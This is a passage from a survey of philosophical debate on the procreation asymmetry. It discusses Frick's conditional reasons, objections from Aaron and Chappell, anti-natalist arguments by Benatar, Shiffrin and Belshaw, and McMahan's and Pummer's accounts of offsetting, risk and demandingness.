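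Frick's deeper explanation is that if we create someone, we have a reason, for her sake, to want her life to go as well as possible in absolute terms. If X's life is mediocre because of an inborn illness, we have reason to regret this for X's sake, even though X could not have been better off. By having Y, the woman brings the world closer to how she would ideally want it to be.

The explanation needs the restriction "if I am to create a new person at all". Without it, the woman might seem to have a reason not to have even Y. There is no limit to how happy a life could be, so every child's life will fall short of the ideal, and having no child avoids any shortfall. Frick argues that his view does not commit us to anti-natalism, but the reason to avoid shortfalls doesn't by itself explain why it should apply only when we compare one child with another.

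Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, also looks for support outside procreation. He imagines that we can employ either of two people for the same sum. One lives in a country where taxes are so high that she would keep only a small fraction of her wages. Her pay would be adequate, but the other candidate's would be more adequate. He thinks we have a reason to employ the other candidate, although we have no reason to employ anyone merely because we would pay them adequately.

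### Where the asymmetry comes from

Bykvist and Campbell think Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones. But they argue that it can explain the asymmetry only by appealing to another, unexplained asymmetry that in effect reaffirms the first. They also argue that the wide-scope principle doesn't help provide a satisfactory explanation.

Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, shows how such a problem can arise. Suppose you have a reason to make the conditional "if you create someone, you fail to make her happy" false. The only way to do that is to create someone and make her happy. This reason is just as conditional in form as Frick's, but it favours pressing Eve's button. If we had both reasons, procreation would be symmetrical. We can't tell from the logic of conditionals which of them we have.

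Frick anticipated part of this. He acknowledges that his notion of a standard is asymmetrical, since we have reasons to avoid failing a standard but none to bring about situations in which we meet one. He says it would beg the question to rely on this notion without first arguing that we have no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. The argument from an absent person is meant to show this. If it works, we have grounds for rejecting Aaron's additional reason. But on this reply, the wide-scope principle mostly organises the two verdicts, and something else has to explain why they differ.

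Frick criticises Melinda Roberts's variabilism, the view that missing out on welfare matters morally only in outcomes where the person who misses out exists. He objects that Roberts supports this distinction only by showing that it yields the asymmetry. Without the earlier argument from an absent person, his own theory would be open to the same objection.

The inference rules also have a gap. Aaron points out that Frick shows how to derive a plain reason only when the agent cannot avoid failing the standard. Some prospective parents could give a child a decent life but will foreseeably neglect it so badly that its life won't be worth living. The second rule doesn't apply to them, because a good life is possible, yet the foreseeable misery seems to be a reason for them not to conceive. Frick could reply that they violate the Threshold Requirement if they have the child and neglect it. That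 would explain what is wrong with doing both, but not why the prospect of neglect counts against conceiving.

### Reasons for a world and reasons against it

Chappell objects to the argument from an absent person. He first accuses Frick of conflating the idea that our reasons concern particular people, whose welfare matters for their own sakes, with the idea that these reasons can't favour bringing new people into existence. A utilitarian can accept the first idea and reject the second by holding that each person's welfare, including that of new people, has separate value, so that people are not replaceable containers. The complaint about containers then gives no ground for thinking that reasons to benefit depend on existence.

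Frick considers the view that we should create happy people because this benefits each of them. He grants that it avoids some of the problems of total utilitarianism, but rejects it because he thinks we have reasons to benefit people only on condition that they exist. So Chappell is right that the complaint about containers can't settle the matter, but Frick's argument here is separate from that complaint.

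Chappell's second objection is that this argument covers only what we would have reason to lament. If Eve never exists, nobody has a reason, for her sake, to lament her missing happiness. But if Zeke never exists, nobody has a reason, for his sake, to be pleased that his misery is missing, and we still think there was a reason to avoid creating him. Frick explains that reason by looking at the outcome in which Zeke does exist, where he matters and his life is bad for him. Chappell asks why we can't do the same for Eve. In the outcome in which she exists, she matters and her life is good for her, so that outcome should have something in its favour.

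Aaron raises a similar objection by asking what it means to act for someone's sake. If it means only acting because of what would be good or bad for a person, we can avoid creating Zeke for his sake, but we can also create Eve for hers. If it means acting for someone who exists independently of our choice, we can do neither. Frick needs a meaning that allows us to avoid creating Zeke for his sake but not to create Eve for hers. He might find one in the conditional reason, since "if you create her, make her happy for her sake" presupposes that she exists. But Aaron's additional reason presupposes her existence in the same way, and it favours creating Eve.

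The fifth premise, that failing to act on a reason must be of moral concern, could save Frick's argument. If you create Zeke, we can regret it for his sake, but if you don't press Eve's button, there is no one for whose sake we can regret it. The premise also fits Frick's treatment of the non-identity case, because if the woman has X, we can regret for X's sake that X's life isn't better. But someone who believes in a duty to create Eve thinks that an outcome can be regrettable because it lacks something good, even if no one in it has missed out. Frick's argument will not persuade this person, since Frick assumes that we can regret a lack of welfare only for the sake of someone who exists. The argument is more useful to someone who already shares that assumption and wants to know whether it is compatible with preferring Y to X.

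Readers who distinguish requiring from permitting reasons may also doubt that the fifth premise covers both. There can be a reason to give a gift that nobody has to give, even if it is of no moral concern when nobody gives it. If the premise covers only requiring reasons, Frick's argument would show at most that Eve's happiness can't require us to create her, which would still rule out a procreative duty based on her happiness.

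### Are people like promises?

If the argument from an absent person is inconclusive, the analogies become more important, because they might show that we have to give up teleology even if we ignore procreation. Aaron denies this. If you are going to bring a friend some cookies, promising first usually does no additional good. But breaking a promise disappoints people and damages trust. A teleologist who thinks that broken promises are bad, but that kept ones have no value in themselves, can therefore explain the promising asymmetry without conditional reasons.

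Making a promise can do good. If your friend is having a terrible morning and only the promise of an afternoon visit with cookies would cheer her up, you have a reason to make the promise and keep it. This fits Aaron's diagnosis that we lack a reason to make promises when they add nothing good. Creating Eve, like cheering up your friend, adds something good for someone.

He deals with other parallels in the same way. A teacher has a reason not to set an unfair exam, but no reason to set an extra exam just because it would be fair. You have a reason not to make someone want you to scratch her nose if you won't do it, but no reason to give her the desire just to satisfy it. Plausibly, neither the extra exam nor the satisfied desire adds anything of value. But if learning an instrument would be good for a child who wanted to play, you do have a reason to encourage that desire.

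Frick could say that a happy life is like a kept promise after all, because it is good for the person who lives it but does not make the world better overall. This claim is part of the evaluative asymmetry, which he derives from the normative one. Aaron replies that this only moves the disagreement, since we now need to know why a miserable life makes the world worse when a happy one doesn't make it better.

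The justice analogy depends on what justice is. Aaron distinguishes several possibilities:

- Perhaps injustice is bad and justice merely neutral. Justice is then like promise-keeping, and adding just people adds nothing good.
- Perhaps justice matters only because it makes people's lives better. If it is merely a means to this, we have no reason to create people for the sake of justice itself. If just relationships are part of a good life, the claim that we needn't create people to have them just repeats the claim about happy lives.
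- Perhaps, as on John Rawls's view, principles of justice apply to people who take part in a cooperative practice. Those people must treat one another justly, but justice gives outsiders no reason to join. There is then no contrast between existing and new people like the one we find with welfare.

This shows that someone can agree with Frick about promises and justice and still think that we have a reason to create Eve.

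Chappell finds the comparison between people and promises offensive. A promise in itself has only a downside, since the best you can do after making one is to avoid breaking it. If people are like this, he says, a world without anyone is as good as a world of happy people, at least as far as the people's own value is concerned. Frick can answer that he ranks people much higher than promises. He thinks that once people exist, we have reasons to keep improving their lives well beyond the point at which they are worth living. This answers the charge that his view disrespects existing people, but not Chappell's point about the empty world. To prefer the populated world, Frick needs a reason that doesn't come from the happiness of the people in it.

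### Doubts about the Selection Requirement

Aaron also tests the wages example, because Frick needs it to show that his solution to the non-identity problem isn't ad hoc. Our intuition about the example may come from a dislike of greedy tax authorities, or from the thought that the better-paid worker will benefit more. To remove these influences, Aaron imagines two freelance graphic designers. After tax, one would keep $4,000 and the other $5,000, both clearly adequate payments. Each would buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's because of an import tax. Prices are otherwise the same on average, so the higher payment does no more good. In Aaron's experience, people think it doesn't matter which designer you employ.

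One could reply that the larger payment isn't more adequate, because it leaves the second designer no better off. The example would then no longer count against Frick's principle, but it wouldn't support it either. Aaron thinks the same problem affects Frick's other examples, such as the choice between a promise to one person that you would keep fully and a promise to another that you would keep only partly. If we prefer the first, this may be because it would do more good. The Selection Requirement might still be correct, but the main evidence for it would be the judgement about X and Y that it was meant to explain.

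Chappell raises a different difficulty, about how to compare two people's standards. Suppose X would have an inborn condition that limits how happy X could ever be, but X's life would be as good as that condition allows. Y would be much happier but would fall slightly short of Y's own maximum. If we measure each life against what was possible for that person, the woman should have X rather than Y. Frick avoids this result by measuring both lives on the same absolute scale, which has no upper limit.

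But Chappell thinks a single scale fits badly with a theory based on regret. A happy chicken's life is much less rich than a human being's, but it seems wrong to regret this for the chicken's sake. If we had to choose between creating a happy chicken and a happy human being, the obvious reason to choose the human being is that their life would contain more good. Frick can't say this without reintroducing a reason to create good lives. He could limit his principle to beings of the same kind, which would still cover X and Y. Aaron's theory of unfulfilled potential handles the chicken case by using a different standard for each kind of being.

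### Creation as a process

Earl tries to defend the asymmetry without introducing a new kind of reason. He starts from a dilemma about moral actualism, his term for the view that only actual people count. He assumes that people whose existence depends on our future choices are merely possible until we create them. If moral actualism is true, Zeke's misery seems to be no reason against creating him, but if it is false, Eve's happiness seems to be a reason to create her. Either way, we lose half of the asymmetry.

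Earl's solution is that creating a person takes time. He imagines Anjali, who knows that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway, because she wants the experience of discovering that she is pregnant, and ends the pregnancy in the first trimester as planned. She may have acted wrongly in some other way, but nobody has suffered a miserable life or run a significant risk of one. He therefore replaces the two halves of the asymmetry with narrower claims:

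- If a person would be miserable, that is a strong moral reason not to finish creating the person.
- If a person would be happy, that is no moral reason to begin creating the person.

Once Anjali is pregnant, there is someone actual, or on some views someone who will be actual if the pregnancy continues, whose misery she can prevent. A moral actualist can therefore accept the first claim. They can also accept the second, because before conception the person is merely possible.

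This solution has trouble with acts of creation that nobody could stop once they had begun. Earl discusses a dying scientist who can switch on a machine that will combine a sperm and an egg, gestate the embryo and deliver a child with a miserable life. When the scientist decides, there is nobody yet whose creation he could stop. Zeke's button poses the same problem. Earl replies that such cases are very improbable and that we can criticise the scientist on other grounds, for example because he is capricious or adds unnecessary suffering to the universe. But if suffering counts against an act no matter whose it is, it is hard to explain why happiness doesn't likewise count in favour of one.

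Earl also accepts that if a fetus's future misery is a strong reason to end a pregnancy, it is more consistent to treat its future happiness as a strong reason to continue one. He adds that other reasons can outweigh this one and that a woman's rights over her body may exempt her from acting on it. He concedes that his claim about happy people is true only if moral actualism is true, which he doesn't try to show. Moral actualism, like other forms of actualism, doesn't help with the non-identity case, so Earl's account explains less than Frick's, though we also have to accept less to adopt it.

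### Desires and beliefs

Another way to make the asymmetry less mysterious is to find it outside procreation. Li's *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons* offers two examples. In one, Mary has no desire for a new drug, but if she tries it, she will want it intensely every morning. If her dealer has no steady supply, she has a reason not to try it. If he can give her an unlimited free supply, her new desire would always be satisfied, but this doesn't seem to be a reason to start.

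The other example is about belief. Jane is looking at a book about how much a cloud weighs, and she knows she will believe whatever she reads in it. If the bookseller warns her the book is wrong, she has a reason not to buy it, even if she will have forgotten the warning by the time she reads it. If he tells her it is right, this alone doesn't seem to be a reason to buy it, unless she cares how much clouds weigh or needs to know.

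Li points out that Frick's explanation can't cover these cases. People may matter because they have dignity or rights, but it makes no sense to say this of a desire or a belief. Li's own proposal, the Foreseen Value Asymmetry, applies when the value of an outcome depends on what we do. The fact that an act would make things worse if we did it is a reason not to do it, even if the act isn't actually worse. But the fact that an act would make things better only if we did it is not a reason to do it.

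To apply this to procreation, Li uses an actualist view of value, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for actual people. If you created Zeke, that would be worse for someone actual, so you have a reason not to create him whether or not you do. If you created Eve, that would be better for someone actual, but as long as you don't create her, it isn't better for anyone, so you have no reason to create her. Unlike the simplest actualist theories, Li's theory doesn't make your reasons depend on what you will do. Like Spencer's, it lets us be glad that a happy person exists without regretting that another was never born.

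He defends the principle by arguing that we shouldn't be able to justify acts by doing them. It would be unwise to let a government agency authorise its own activities after the fact, but harmless to let it create new limits on them. This supports the principle only if creating Eve makes her happiness valuable. Someone who thinks her happiness already counts in favour of pressing the button isn't trying to create a reason by acting.

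Li uses actualism as an illustration and thinks that other views on which value varies in this way could replace it. The actualist version has a familiar problem. If the woman had X, that would not be worse for anyone, so the principle gives her no reason against having X. Aaron's reply about the itchy nose could also be made to the examples about Mary and Jane. Satisfying a craving that Mary never needed to have may add nothing good to her life, and a true belief about the weight of a cloud may be worth nothing to Jane, whereas Eve's 60 happy years would be good for Eve.

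## Whether having children is still permissible if happiness gives no reason to create

Eve is a convenient example because she never suffers. Real children do, and this makes trouble for anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry. The trouble takes the form of an argument for anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong, always or in present conditions, to create new people. If we leave out effects on people who exist anyway, it runs as follows:

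1. The evils in a life are a reason not to create it.
2. Every human life contains some evils.
3. The goods in a life are no reason to create it.
4. So there is always a reason against creating someone and never a reason in favour.
5. So it is always wrong to create someone.

You could weaken premise 1 so that evils count only when they make a life miserable on balance. But a large population will almost certainly include some miserable lives. Suppose couples have 1,000 children, of whom 990 will live at welfare level 50 and 10 at level −50. The happy lives contain 49,500 units of welfare and the miserable ones −500, so the total is 49,000. If the happy lives count for nothing, only the −500 is left, and it seems that nobody should have had children. A single couple with a 1% risk of having a miserable child faces the same problem. The child's expected welfare is 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 50 = 49,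 but it is −0.5 if we ignore the chance of a happy life. The 1% figure is invented, but the argument works for any risk above zero.

Few defenders of the asymmetry welcome this conclusion. McMahan says most people accept both claims of the asymmetry and a third, that it is permissible to create a happy person even though there is no reason to. It is difficult to hold all three claims together.

### Two jobs for the goods in a life

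The weak point is the step from 4 to 5, which assumes that only a reason in favour could make up for a reason against. McMahan distinguishes two functions that goods might have. In their reason-giving function, they count in favour of creating the life that contains them. In their offsetting function, they make up for the evils in it. What Aaron calls a dampener offsets a reason against doing something without being a reason to do it. For example, a boxer's consent to a fight removes the objection to punching him but doesn't give anyone a reason to punch him. If happiness works like this, the good in a child's life can justify the pain in it without making it worse to have no child.

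Belshaw (2024), in *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry*, accepts that we have no reason to start good lives, but he thinks that starting them is also not permissible. He claims that death is bad only for those who want to go on living, which requires some conception of the future. Newborn babies have none, so a painless death isn't bad for them, and there is no reason for their own sakes to save them. He argues that if there is no reason to save a good life that has just begun, there is no reason to start it either. But he holds that pain is bad whether or not anyone has a view about it in advance, so there is a reason to prevent the pains that the baby would suffer.

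As McMahan reads Belshaw, goods count for nothing unless someone desires them, so a baby's pleasure an hour from now can't offset even a smaller pain it feels now. If we think only of the baby, it would follow that we should kill it. Belshaw accepts this but adds that adults' desire to have children is often important enough to override it. McMahan complains that Belshaw never explains how self-interest could justify repeatedly inflicting uncompensated suffering on an innocent infant.

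McMahan also attacks the premise that undesired goods don't count. Suppose that, without making anyone worse off, you can ensure that an infant will have much more good in its life if it reaches 30. The infant can't want this, but you surely have some reason to do it. The case of the couple who could have waited six weeks and had a child with a normal sense of smell raises a similar problem, because on Belshaw's view the extra good in that child's life gave them no reason to wait.

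The couple's case supports only part of what McMahan needs, since someone like Frick can say that extra good counts when we compare two children but not when we compare a child with nobody. McMahan's better argument is that if suffering is impersonally bad, as Belshaw's argument requires, impersonal goodness should be able to offset it. Belshaw allows that a person can rationally accept a debilitating operation to live longer, so he thinks goods can offset evils in an adult's life. He would have to explain why they can't do so when we decide whether to start a life.

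In *A Response to McMahan*, Belshaw (2024) agrees that adults' concern to go on living generally far outstrips that of babies and animals, but he still denies that there is always some reason to start a good life. To reach anti-natalism, he also has to deny that a life's goods can offset its evils.

### McMahan's weak asymmetry

McMahan's own solution is to let goods do both jobs and give up the strict asymmetry. He ranks four reasons from strongest to weakest, where the harms and benefits are of equal size:

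1. The reason not to harm someone who exists independently of the act.
2. The reason not to create someone who will suffer the same harm.
3. The reason to benefit someone who exists independently of the act.
4. The reason to create someone who will enjoy the same benefit.

The first two reasons are nearly equal in strength. The fourth is clearly weaker than the third, because nobody is worse off if we don't act on it. The gap between harms and benefits is therefore wider in creation than elsewhere, which explains why the strict asymmetry is tempting. But even a weak reason is enough to justify the 1,000 births. The happy lives contain 99 times as much happiness as the miserable ones contain misery, so a unit of happiness only has to count for more than 1/99 as much as a unit of misery.

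McMahan admits that his view has unwelcome results. It implies that we have a reason to create happy people, a claim most people reject. It also makes it hard to see why the reason to have a happier child instead of a less happy one seems stronger than the reason to have a happy child at all, even though having a happy child produces some good rather than none.

The most serious problem is a version of the sadistic conclusion. Suppose evils count double. A life with 15 units of good and 10 of evil is worth living, but it counts as 15 − 20 = −5, so there is a reason not to create it. A wholly miserable life with 20 units of evil counts as −40. Nine lives of the first kind count as −45 together, so creating them would be worse than creating the miserable one. McMahan thinks his view may not imply this, and he still considers it the most plausible one available. He expects any coherent theory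 of procreation to contradict some common judgement, because he thinks our judgements are probably inconsistent with one another.

### Benatar's asymmetry of pleasure and pain

David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist, reaches his conclusion by comparing a person's existence with her never existing. Lo Sapio (2024), in *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity’s Cosmic Significance*, sets out the comparison like this:

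| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | There is some, which is bad | There is none, which is good |
| Pleasure | There is some, which is good | There is none, which is not bad |

Never existing has an advantage in the first row, but Benatar thinks existence has none in the second, because the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He concludes that it is better never to exist, even if the life would be blissful except for a single pinprick. But he doesn't think we should kill people who already exist, because death would deprive them of future pleasures. Belshaw finds this combination of views odd. If you are 39 and will have a toothache next year, the toothache gives nobody a reason to regret that you were born, so it is hard to see why it was a reason not to create you.

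Benatar supports the table by arguing that it explains other judgements, above all that we have a duty not to create people who will suffer but no duty to create happy ones. A rival explanation is that raising children is too great a burden to be a duty. Benatar objects that we would then have a duty to create happy people whenever the burden was small. Hedberg, in *Unraveling the Asymmetry in Procreative Ethics*, sees nothing wrong with that implication.

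Many critics attack the table itself. Lo Sapio reports that McMahan and others find it hard to see how the absence of pain could be good for a person who never exists. Mogensen makes a more damaging objection in *Do not go gentle* (2021), because he grants the table but denies that Benatar's conclusion follows from it. He imagines a possible person called Davina, whose life would have two periods.

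| Possibility | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Davina never exists | – | – |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

The mild life contains no suffering, and Benatar says such a life is "neither a harm nor a benefit", so it isn't worse for Davina than never existing. The mixed life seems better for her than the mild one, since the extra pleasure in the first period easily makes up for the pain in the second. But if the mixed life were worse than never existing, the mild life would be too. So the mixed life can't be worse than never existing, although it contains pain.

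Benatar could insist that the mild life is better for Davina than the mixed one. But Southan observes in *Summary* that most of us would welcome a small pain if it came with much more pleasure. *Benatar and Beyond* (2023) likewise accepts the asymmetry between pleasure and pain but denies that this makes it better never to have existed.

Benatar separately argues that we greatly overestimate how good our lives are, because we are biased towards optimism, get used to bad conditions and compare ourselves with people who are worse off. If he is right, then even if goods can offset evils, the goods in most lives may be too small to do so. However, getting used to a bad condition can also make it less bad to live with, so adaptation does not always show that we have overestimated our lives.

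### Harm without consent

Seana Shiffrin's argument relies on a difference between preventing harm and conferring benefits. If someone is stuck in a car that is about to explode, and you can pull him out only by breaking his arm, you may break it without his consent because you save him from a greater harm. But you may not break a stranger's arm without his consent to improve his memory, even if he would gain more than he lost. Lo Sapio reports that Shiffrin places procreation in the second category. Never existing doesn't harm anyone, so creating people doesn't rescue them from anything. It exposes them to pain and death for benefits they didn't need, and they can't consent beforehand. We can't rely on what they would have agreed to either, because no one exists yet whose values could settle the question. She concludes that procreation is morally dubious, which is a weaker verdict than Benatar's.

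According to this argument, goods can offset evils only if the person agrees. The main difficulty is that the stranger differs from a future child in more than one way. You override the stranger's will and break his sound arm, whereas creating a child overrides nobody's will and doesn't leave the child worse off than before. So our reaction to the broken arm may have little to do with procreation. Even with existing children, we don't always require consent for pure benefits. Parents may make a child practise the piano on days when she hates it, though nothing terrible would happen if she never learned to play. Shiffrin could answer that the harms of a whole life are far graver than those of piano practice, but then the argument depends on how bad lives are.

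Frick could reply to both Benatar and Shiffrin by appealing to his Threshold Requirement, on which anyone we create must have a life at least worth living. This standard applies to the life as a whole, so a good life that includes a toothache meets it, and the toothache isn't a separate reason against creating the person. Shiffrin would ask why meeting this standard should make consent unnecessary. The requirement is less useful to Frick in the case of the 1,000 births, because the 10 miserable lives violate it and, on his view, the fact that the 990 happy ones comply with it is no reason to create them.

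### Happiness that permits without requiring

Pummer thinks even a happy person has some complaint about the bad parts of her life. He imagines Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering. Her suffering gives you a requiring reason not to create her, and her happiness gives you no requiring reason to create her. If these were the only reasons, creating her would be wrong. But Pummer adds that her happiness gives you a permitting reason to create her, because she could say something in favour of your act. On his account, an act is wrong only if the requiring reasons favour an alternative and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to defeat them. Sixty years of happiness plausibly give you a strong enough permitting reason, so you may create Amy or decline to.

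The 1,000 births are a harder case, because the people who suffer are not the people who benefit. In another of Pummer's cases, pressing a button creates Albert, who will have 60 years of happiness, and Zara, who will have only 6 months of suffering. Many people think it would be wrong to press it, though they would let you create Amy. If happiness could justify suffering only within the same life, it would be wrong to create billions of very happy people alongside one person whose life was just slightly not worth living. Pummer finds this too extreme. He holds that happiness in other lives can also justify suffering, though less strongly. He suspects that billions of very happy lives could even justify creating Zeke, though no number of barely happy lives could. He doesn't say how to calculate how much happiness is enough, so the 1,000 births could be permissible on his view, but it doesn't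 settle whether they are.

Permitting reasons do not provide everything we might want from offsetting. Suppose that pressing a button would save Fred from breaking his toe but would also create Amy. Pummer thinks you must press it. But Amy's 6 months of suffering presumably give you a stronger requiring reason against pressing it than Fred's toe gives you for pressing it, so if her happiness only made creating her permissible, you could let Fred break his toe. Pummer therefore proposes that happiness can also silence the reason against creating someone, by weakening or removing it. You must then press the button to save Fred's toe. Without Fred, you would still have no duty to press it, because Amy's happiness offsets her suffering without giving you a reason to create her.

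Silencing also helps with some non-identity cases. Suppose that you can create Amy with 40 years of happiness or Bobby with 60, and each would suffer for 6 months. You should create Bobby, because his extra happiness partly silences the reason against creating him, and Amy has no such extra happiness. The couple who could have had a child with a normal sense of smell are in a similar position, if both children would suffer equally.

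But if neither Amy nor Bobby would suffer at all, there is nothing to silence, and on Pummer's view you may create either. He defends this by saying that we find it hard to imagine a life with no suffering. It is still strange that adding the same pinprick to both lives would make it wrong to choose Amy, when the difference of 20 happy years between them is the same with or without it.

### Bad additions and neutral ones

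Mogensen asks whether the evaluative asymmetry makes human extinction desirable. Holtug argued that it does, because if we keep having children, a few of them will be miserable, which makes the outcome worse, while the happiness of the others doesn't make it better. Mogensen replies that this inference relies on what Frick calls the Decomposition Principle, that a bad thing plus a neutral thing adds up to a bad thing.

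Defenders of the asymmetry must reject this principle because of how they understand neutrality. If adding a happy person left the world as good as before, adding her at level 5 would be as good as adding her at level 6, but level 6 is plainly better. They should instead say that adding her makes the world neither better nor worse, nor equally good. The following example shows what this view implies. Only the first person exists in all three outcomes.

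| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B only adds two people with good lives to A, so it isn't worse than A. C seems better than B, because the third person gains 4 units and the second loses only 2. If C were worse than A, then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. So C isn't worse than A, even though it only adds one miserable life and one happy one to A. Broome called this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out bad things.

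We can treat the 1,000 births in the same way. Having 1,000 children who would all live at level 1 is not worse than having none. Compared with having those 1,000 children at level 1, the actual mixture gives 990 children 49 units more each and 10 children 51 units less each, for a total gain of 48,510 and a total loss of 510. If this makes the mixture better than 1,000 lives at level 1, then the mixture isn't worse than having no children.

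The example depends on letting one person's gain make up for another's misery. The asymmetry allows this but doesn't require it, so someone who refuses such trade-offs can still say that C is worse than B. Greedy neutrality also means that adding a happy person can stop a loss to an existing person from making the outcome worse. If we lower the first person's welfare in A from 5 to 4 and add someone at level 4, the result is no longer worse than A. Broome found this so hard to believe that he gave up the neutrality of adding happy people. Since Mogensen discusses only the value of outcomes, his argument doesn't show that having the children would be permissible. The 10 miserable people might have complaints that make the act wrong even if its outcome isn't worse.

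Nebel answers a similar objection to asymmetric comparativism, his view that existence can be worse for someone than never existing but never better. The view seems to rule out a happy life that contains some evils, a happy life that might have turned out badly, and a large happy population with one unhappy member. In each case, creation is worse in some respect and better in none. Nebel replies that being worse in one respect and better in none doesn't always make something worse overall. We can see this by putting numbers into an example of his:

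| Option | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | Never exists |
| B | 100 | Never exists | 50 |
| C | Never exists | 50 | 100 |

B is better than A for the first person and, on Nebel's view, worse for nobody, because a happy life and never existing are incommensurable. Similarly, C is better than B for the third person, and A is better than C for the second. If being better for someone and worse for nobody were enough to make one option better than another, each option would be worse than one of the others, which Nebel thinks is impossible.

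This is a strong reply about the value of outcomes. It is weaker against someone who claims only that, in a choice between two options, we may not do what is worse for some people and better for none, since two options can't form a circle. Nebel acknowledges that he hasn't given a complete theory. One candidate he mentions is a neutral range that includes every welfare level from zero upwards. With a critical level of α, the 1,000 births are worth 49,000 − 1,000α, which is positive if α is below 49 and negative if it is above. Since the range includes levels on both sides of 49, the births are neither better nor worse than no births. If total misery exceeded total happiness, the value would be negative at every level in the range, and having the children would be worse. So on this theory, happiness can offset no more than an equal amount of misery.

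### Deciding under risk

Parents never know in advance how their child's life will go. Pummer describes a tempting but mistaken way of reasoning from this uncertainty to the conclusion that hardly anyone may have a child. Suppose that Amy would have a 99% chance of 60 happy years and a 1% chance of a life that contains only 6 months of suffering. Creating her is then 99% likely to be permissible but not required, and 1% likely to be wrong. On this reasoning, you should play safe and not create her.

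*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) develops principles that reduce choices under uncertainty to choices without it, and choices that affect many people to cases with only one person. According to Pummer, who follows Thomas in dealing with Amy's case, Thomas also recognises requiring reasons not to create miserable lives and permitting reasons to create happy ones. The chance of happiness can therefore help to justify the risk of misery, though it couldn't oblige anyone to take that risk.

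Thomas and Pummer disagree about where the reasons come from. Thomas thinks they depend on a person's overall welfare, or on her expected overall welfare if there is risk. On his view, an ordinary happy life with some pain in it gives no requiring reason against creating it, so permitting reasons have nothing to defeat. Pummer counts happiness and suffering separately because he needs the suffering to explain why we should sometimes create one happy person rather than another. Counting them separately is part of why he has to bring in silencing.

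Appealing to prospects justifies having one child more easily than it justifies the 1,000 births. If each couple has an independent 1% risk of having a miserable child, each child's expected welfare is 49, and each couple can say that they gave their child a good prospect. Yet the chance that none of the 1,000 children will be miserable is only about 1 in 23,000. A planner who creates the same 1,000 people knowing which 10 will be miserable can't tell those 10 that they had a good prospect. Anyone who thinks the couples act permissibly and the planner doesn't must hold that a person's own chance of happiness can justify exposing her to a risk of misery, but that other people's happiness can't justify creating her when her misery is certain.

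## How a reason to create is weighed against costs and other duties

A child's chance of happiness may justify the risk that it will be miserable. Even if that chance also gives people a pro tanto reason to have the child, it doesn't follow that they must. Pregnancy and parenthood are burdensome, people have rights over their own bodies, there are limits to how much we have to do for others, and a new child affects third parties for better or worse. Any of these considerations might defeat the reason.

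### What parents would have to give up

Chappell thinks the burden on parents explains why nobody is obliged to have children. He says pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, and after the birth the parents must either raise the child or give it up for adoption. Few people think we must donate a kidney to a stranger, even one who will die without it. If we needn't make that sacrifice to save a life, it would be surprising if we had to make a greater one to create a life.

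This kind of limit can excuse parents even when the child would gain more than they would lose. Suppose a child would have 50 units of welfare and its parents would lose 20 by having it, so total welfare would rise by 30. If the parents may give their own losses three times the weight, their loss counts as 60, which outweighs the child's 50, and they may decline. They may also choose to have the child anyway. The figure of three is only an illustration, and philosophers disagree about how much extra weight we may give ourselves. But on any fixed multiple, parents would be obligated to have a sufficiently happy child, which in this example means one with more than 60 units of welfare.

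Rights over one's own body might rule out a duty to procreate. Chappell thinks that even people who want children anyway, and would lose nothing by having them, aren't required to. In his view, individuals are sovereign over their bodies and central life projects, and such prerogatives do not easily give way to duties. He compares a duty to have sex, which would be an unacceptable intrusion even on someone who would have enjoyed it. So when he says that procreative duties would demand too much, he means that they would intrude on people as well as reduce their welfare.

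In *What Is the Question to which Anti-Natalism Is the Answer?*, Smyth makes a related point against anti-natalists that also applies to people who argue for a duty to create. Someone deciding whether to have a child asks whether they are ready, whether they could care for it and what it would do to their relationship. Smyth argues that an impartial verdict about which outcomes are best doesn't answer these questions, and that philosophers who think it should override them have to explain why. He assumes a moral verdict must be able to guide the person deliberating, which some moral realists would deny. His point also has little force in the case of Eve's button, which raises none of these questions.

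Avoiding having a miserable child usually requires much less sacrifice than having a happy one. Chappell says that no minimally decent person could want to have a miserable child, so a duty not to have one is no great burden. This difference in sacrifice would explain why we ordinarily have a duty to avoid creating miserable people but no duty to create happy ones, even if we have a reason to do both.

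Sometimes, however, it is a burden not to create a miserable child. Wilma, for example, would be better off with a miserable Pebbles than with no child, yet most of us think she must not have that child. Chappell allows that a burden might be heavy enough to excuse someone from creating a happy person but not to excuse them for creating a miserable one. He explains this with the weak asymmetry, the view that the reason against creating a miserable person is stronger than the reason to create a happy one. So demandingness explains the ordinary cases, but when the burdens are equal he also relies on this difference in strength.

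Effects on third parties can count for or against having a child. In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan describes a common belief that couples have a right to have children but also reasons to stop at one or two, mainly because population growth damages the natural environment. If everyone else would lose more from a birth than the child would gain, the child's happiness couldn't make having the child obligatory.

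Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, argues that overpopulation doesn't fully explain why we don't value extra people, since existing people use resources too. If a new person's demands on the earth outweigh the good in her life, the same must on average be true of people who are already alive, and we should be happy to be rid of them. But we spend a great deal on keeping them alive, so something else must explain why we treat new and existing people differently.

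### Creation that costs nothing

If the burdens of creating people fully explain why we have no duty to do so, we should have that duty when the burdens are removed. Chappell accepts this, which is why he thinks it plausibly wrong to eat the apple and prevent the distant colony from existing. On his view, our freedom not to create happy people depends on how human beings happen to reproduce.

McMahan describes a case that seems to suggest the opposite. You can cause a person to exist who will live happily to 80. Doing so would not burden you, and its effects on everyone else would be neutral overall. McMahan reports that most people see no moral reason to do it. Eve's button is a similar case, and most people apparently think you don't have to press it. The surveys by Spears and by Caviola and colleagues make it less certain that people see no reason to create the happy person, but they don't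 show that people think there is a duty to do so.

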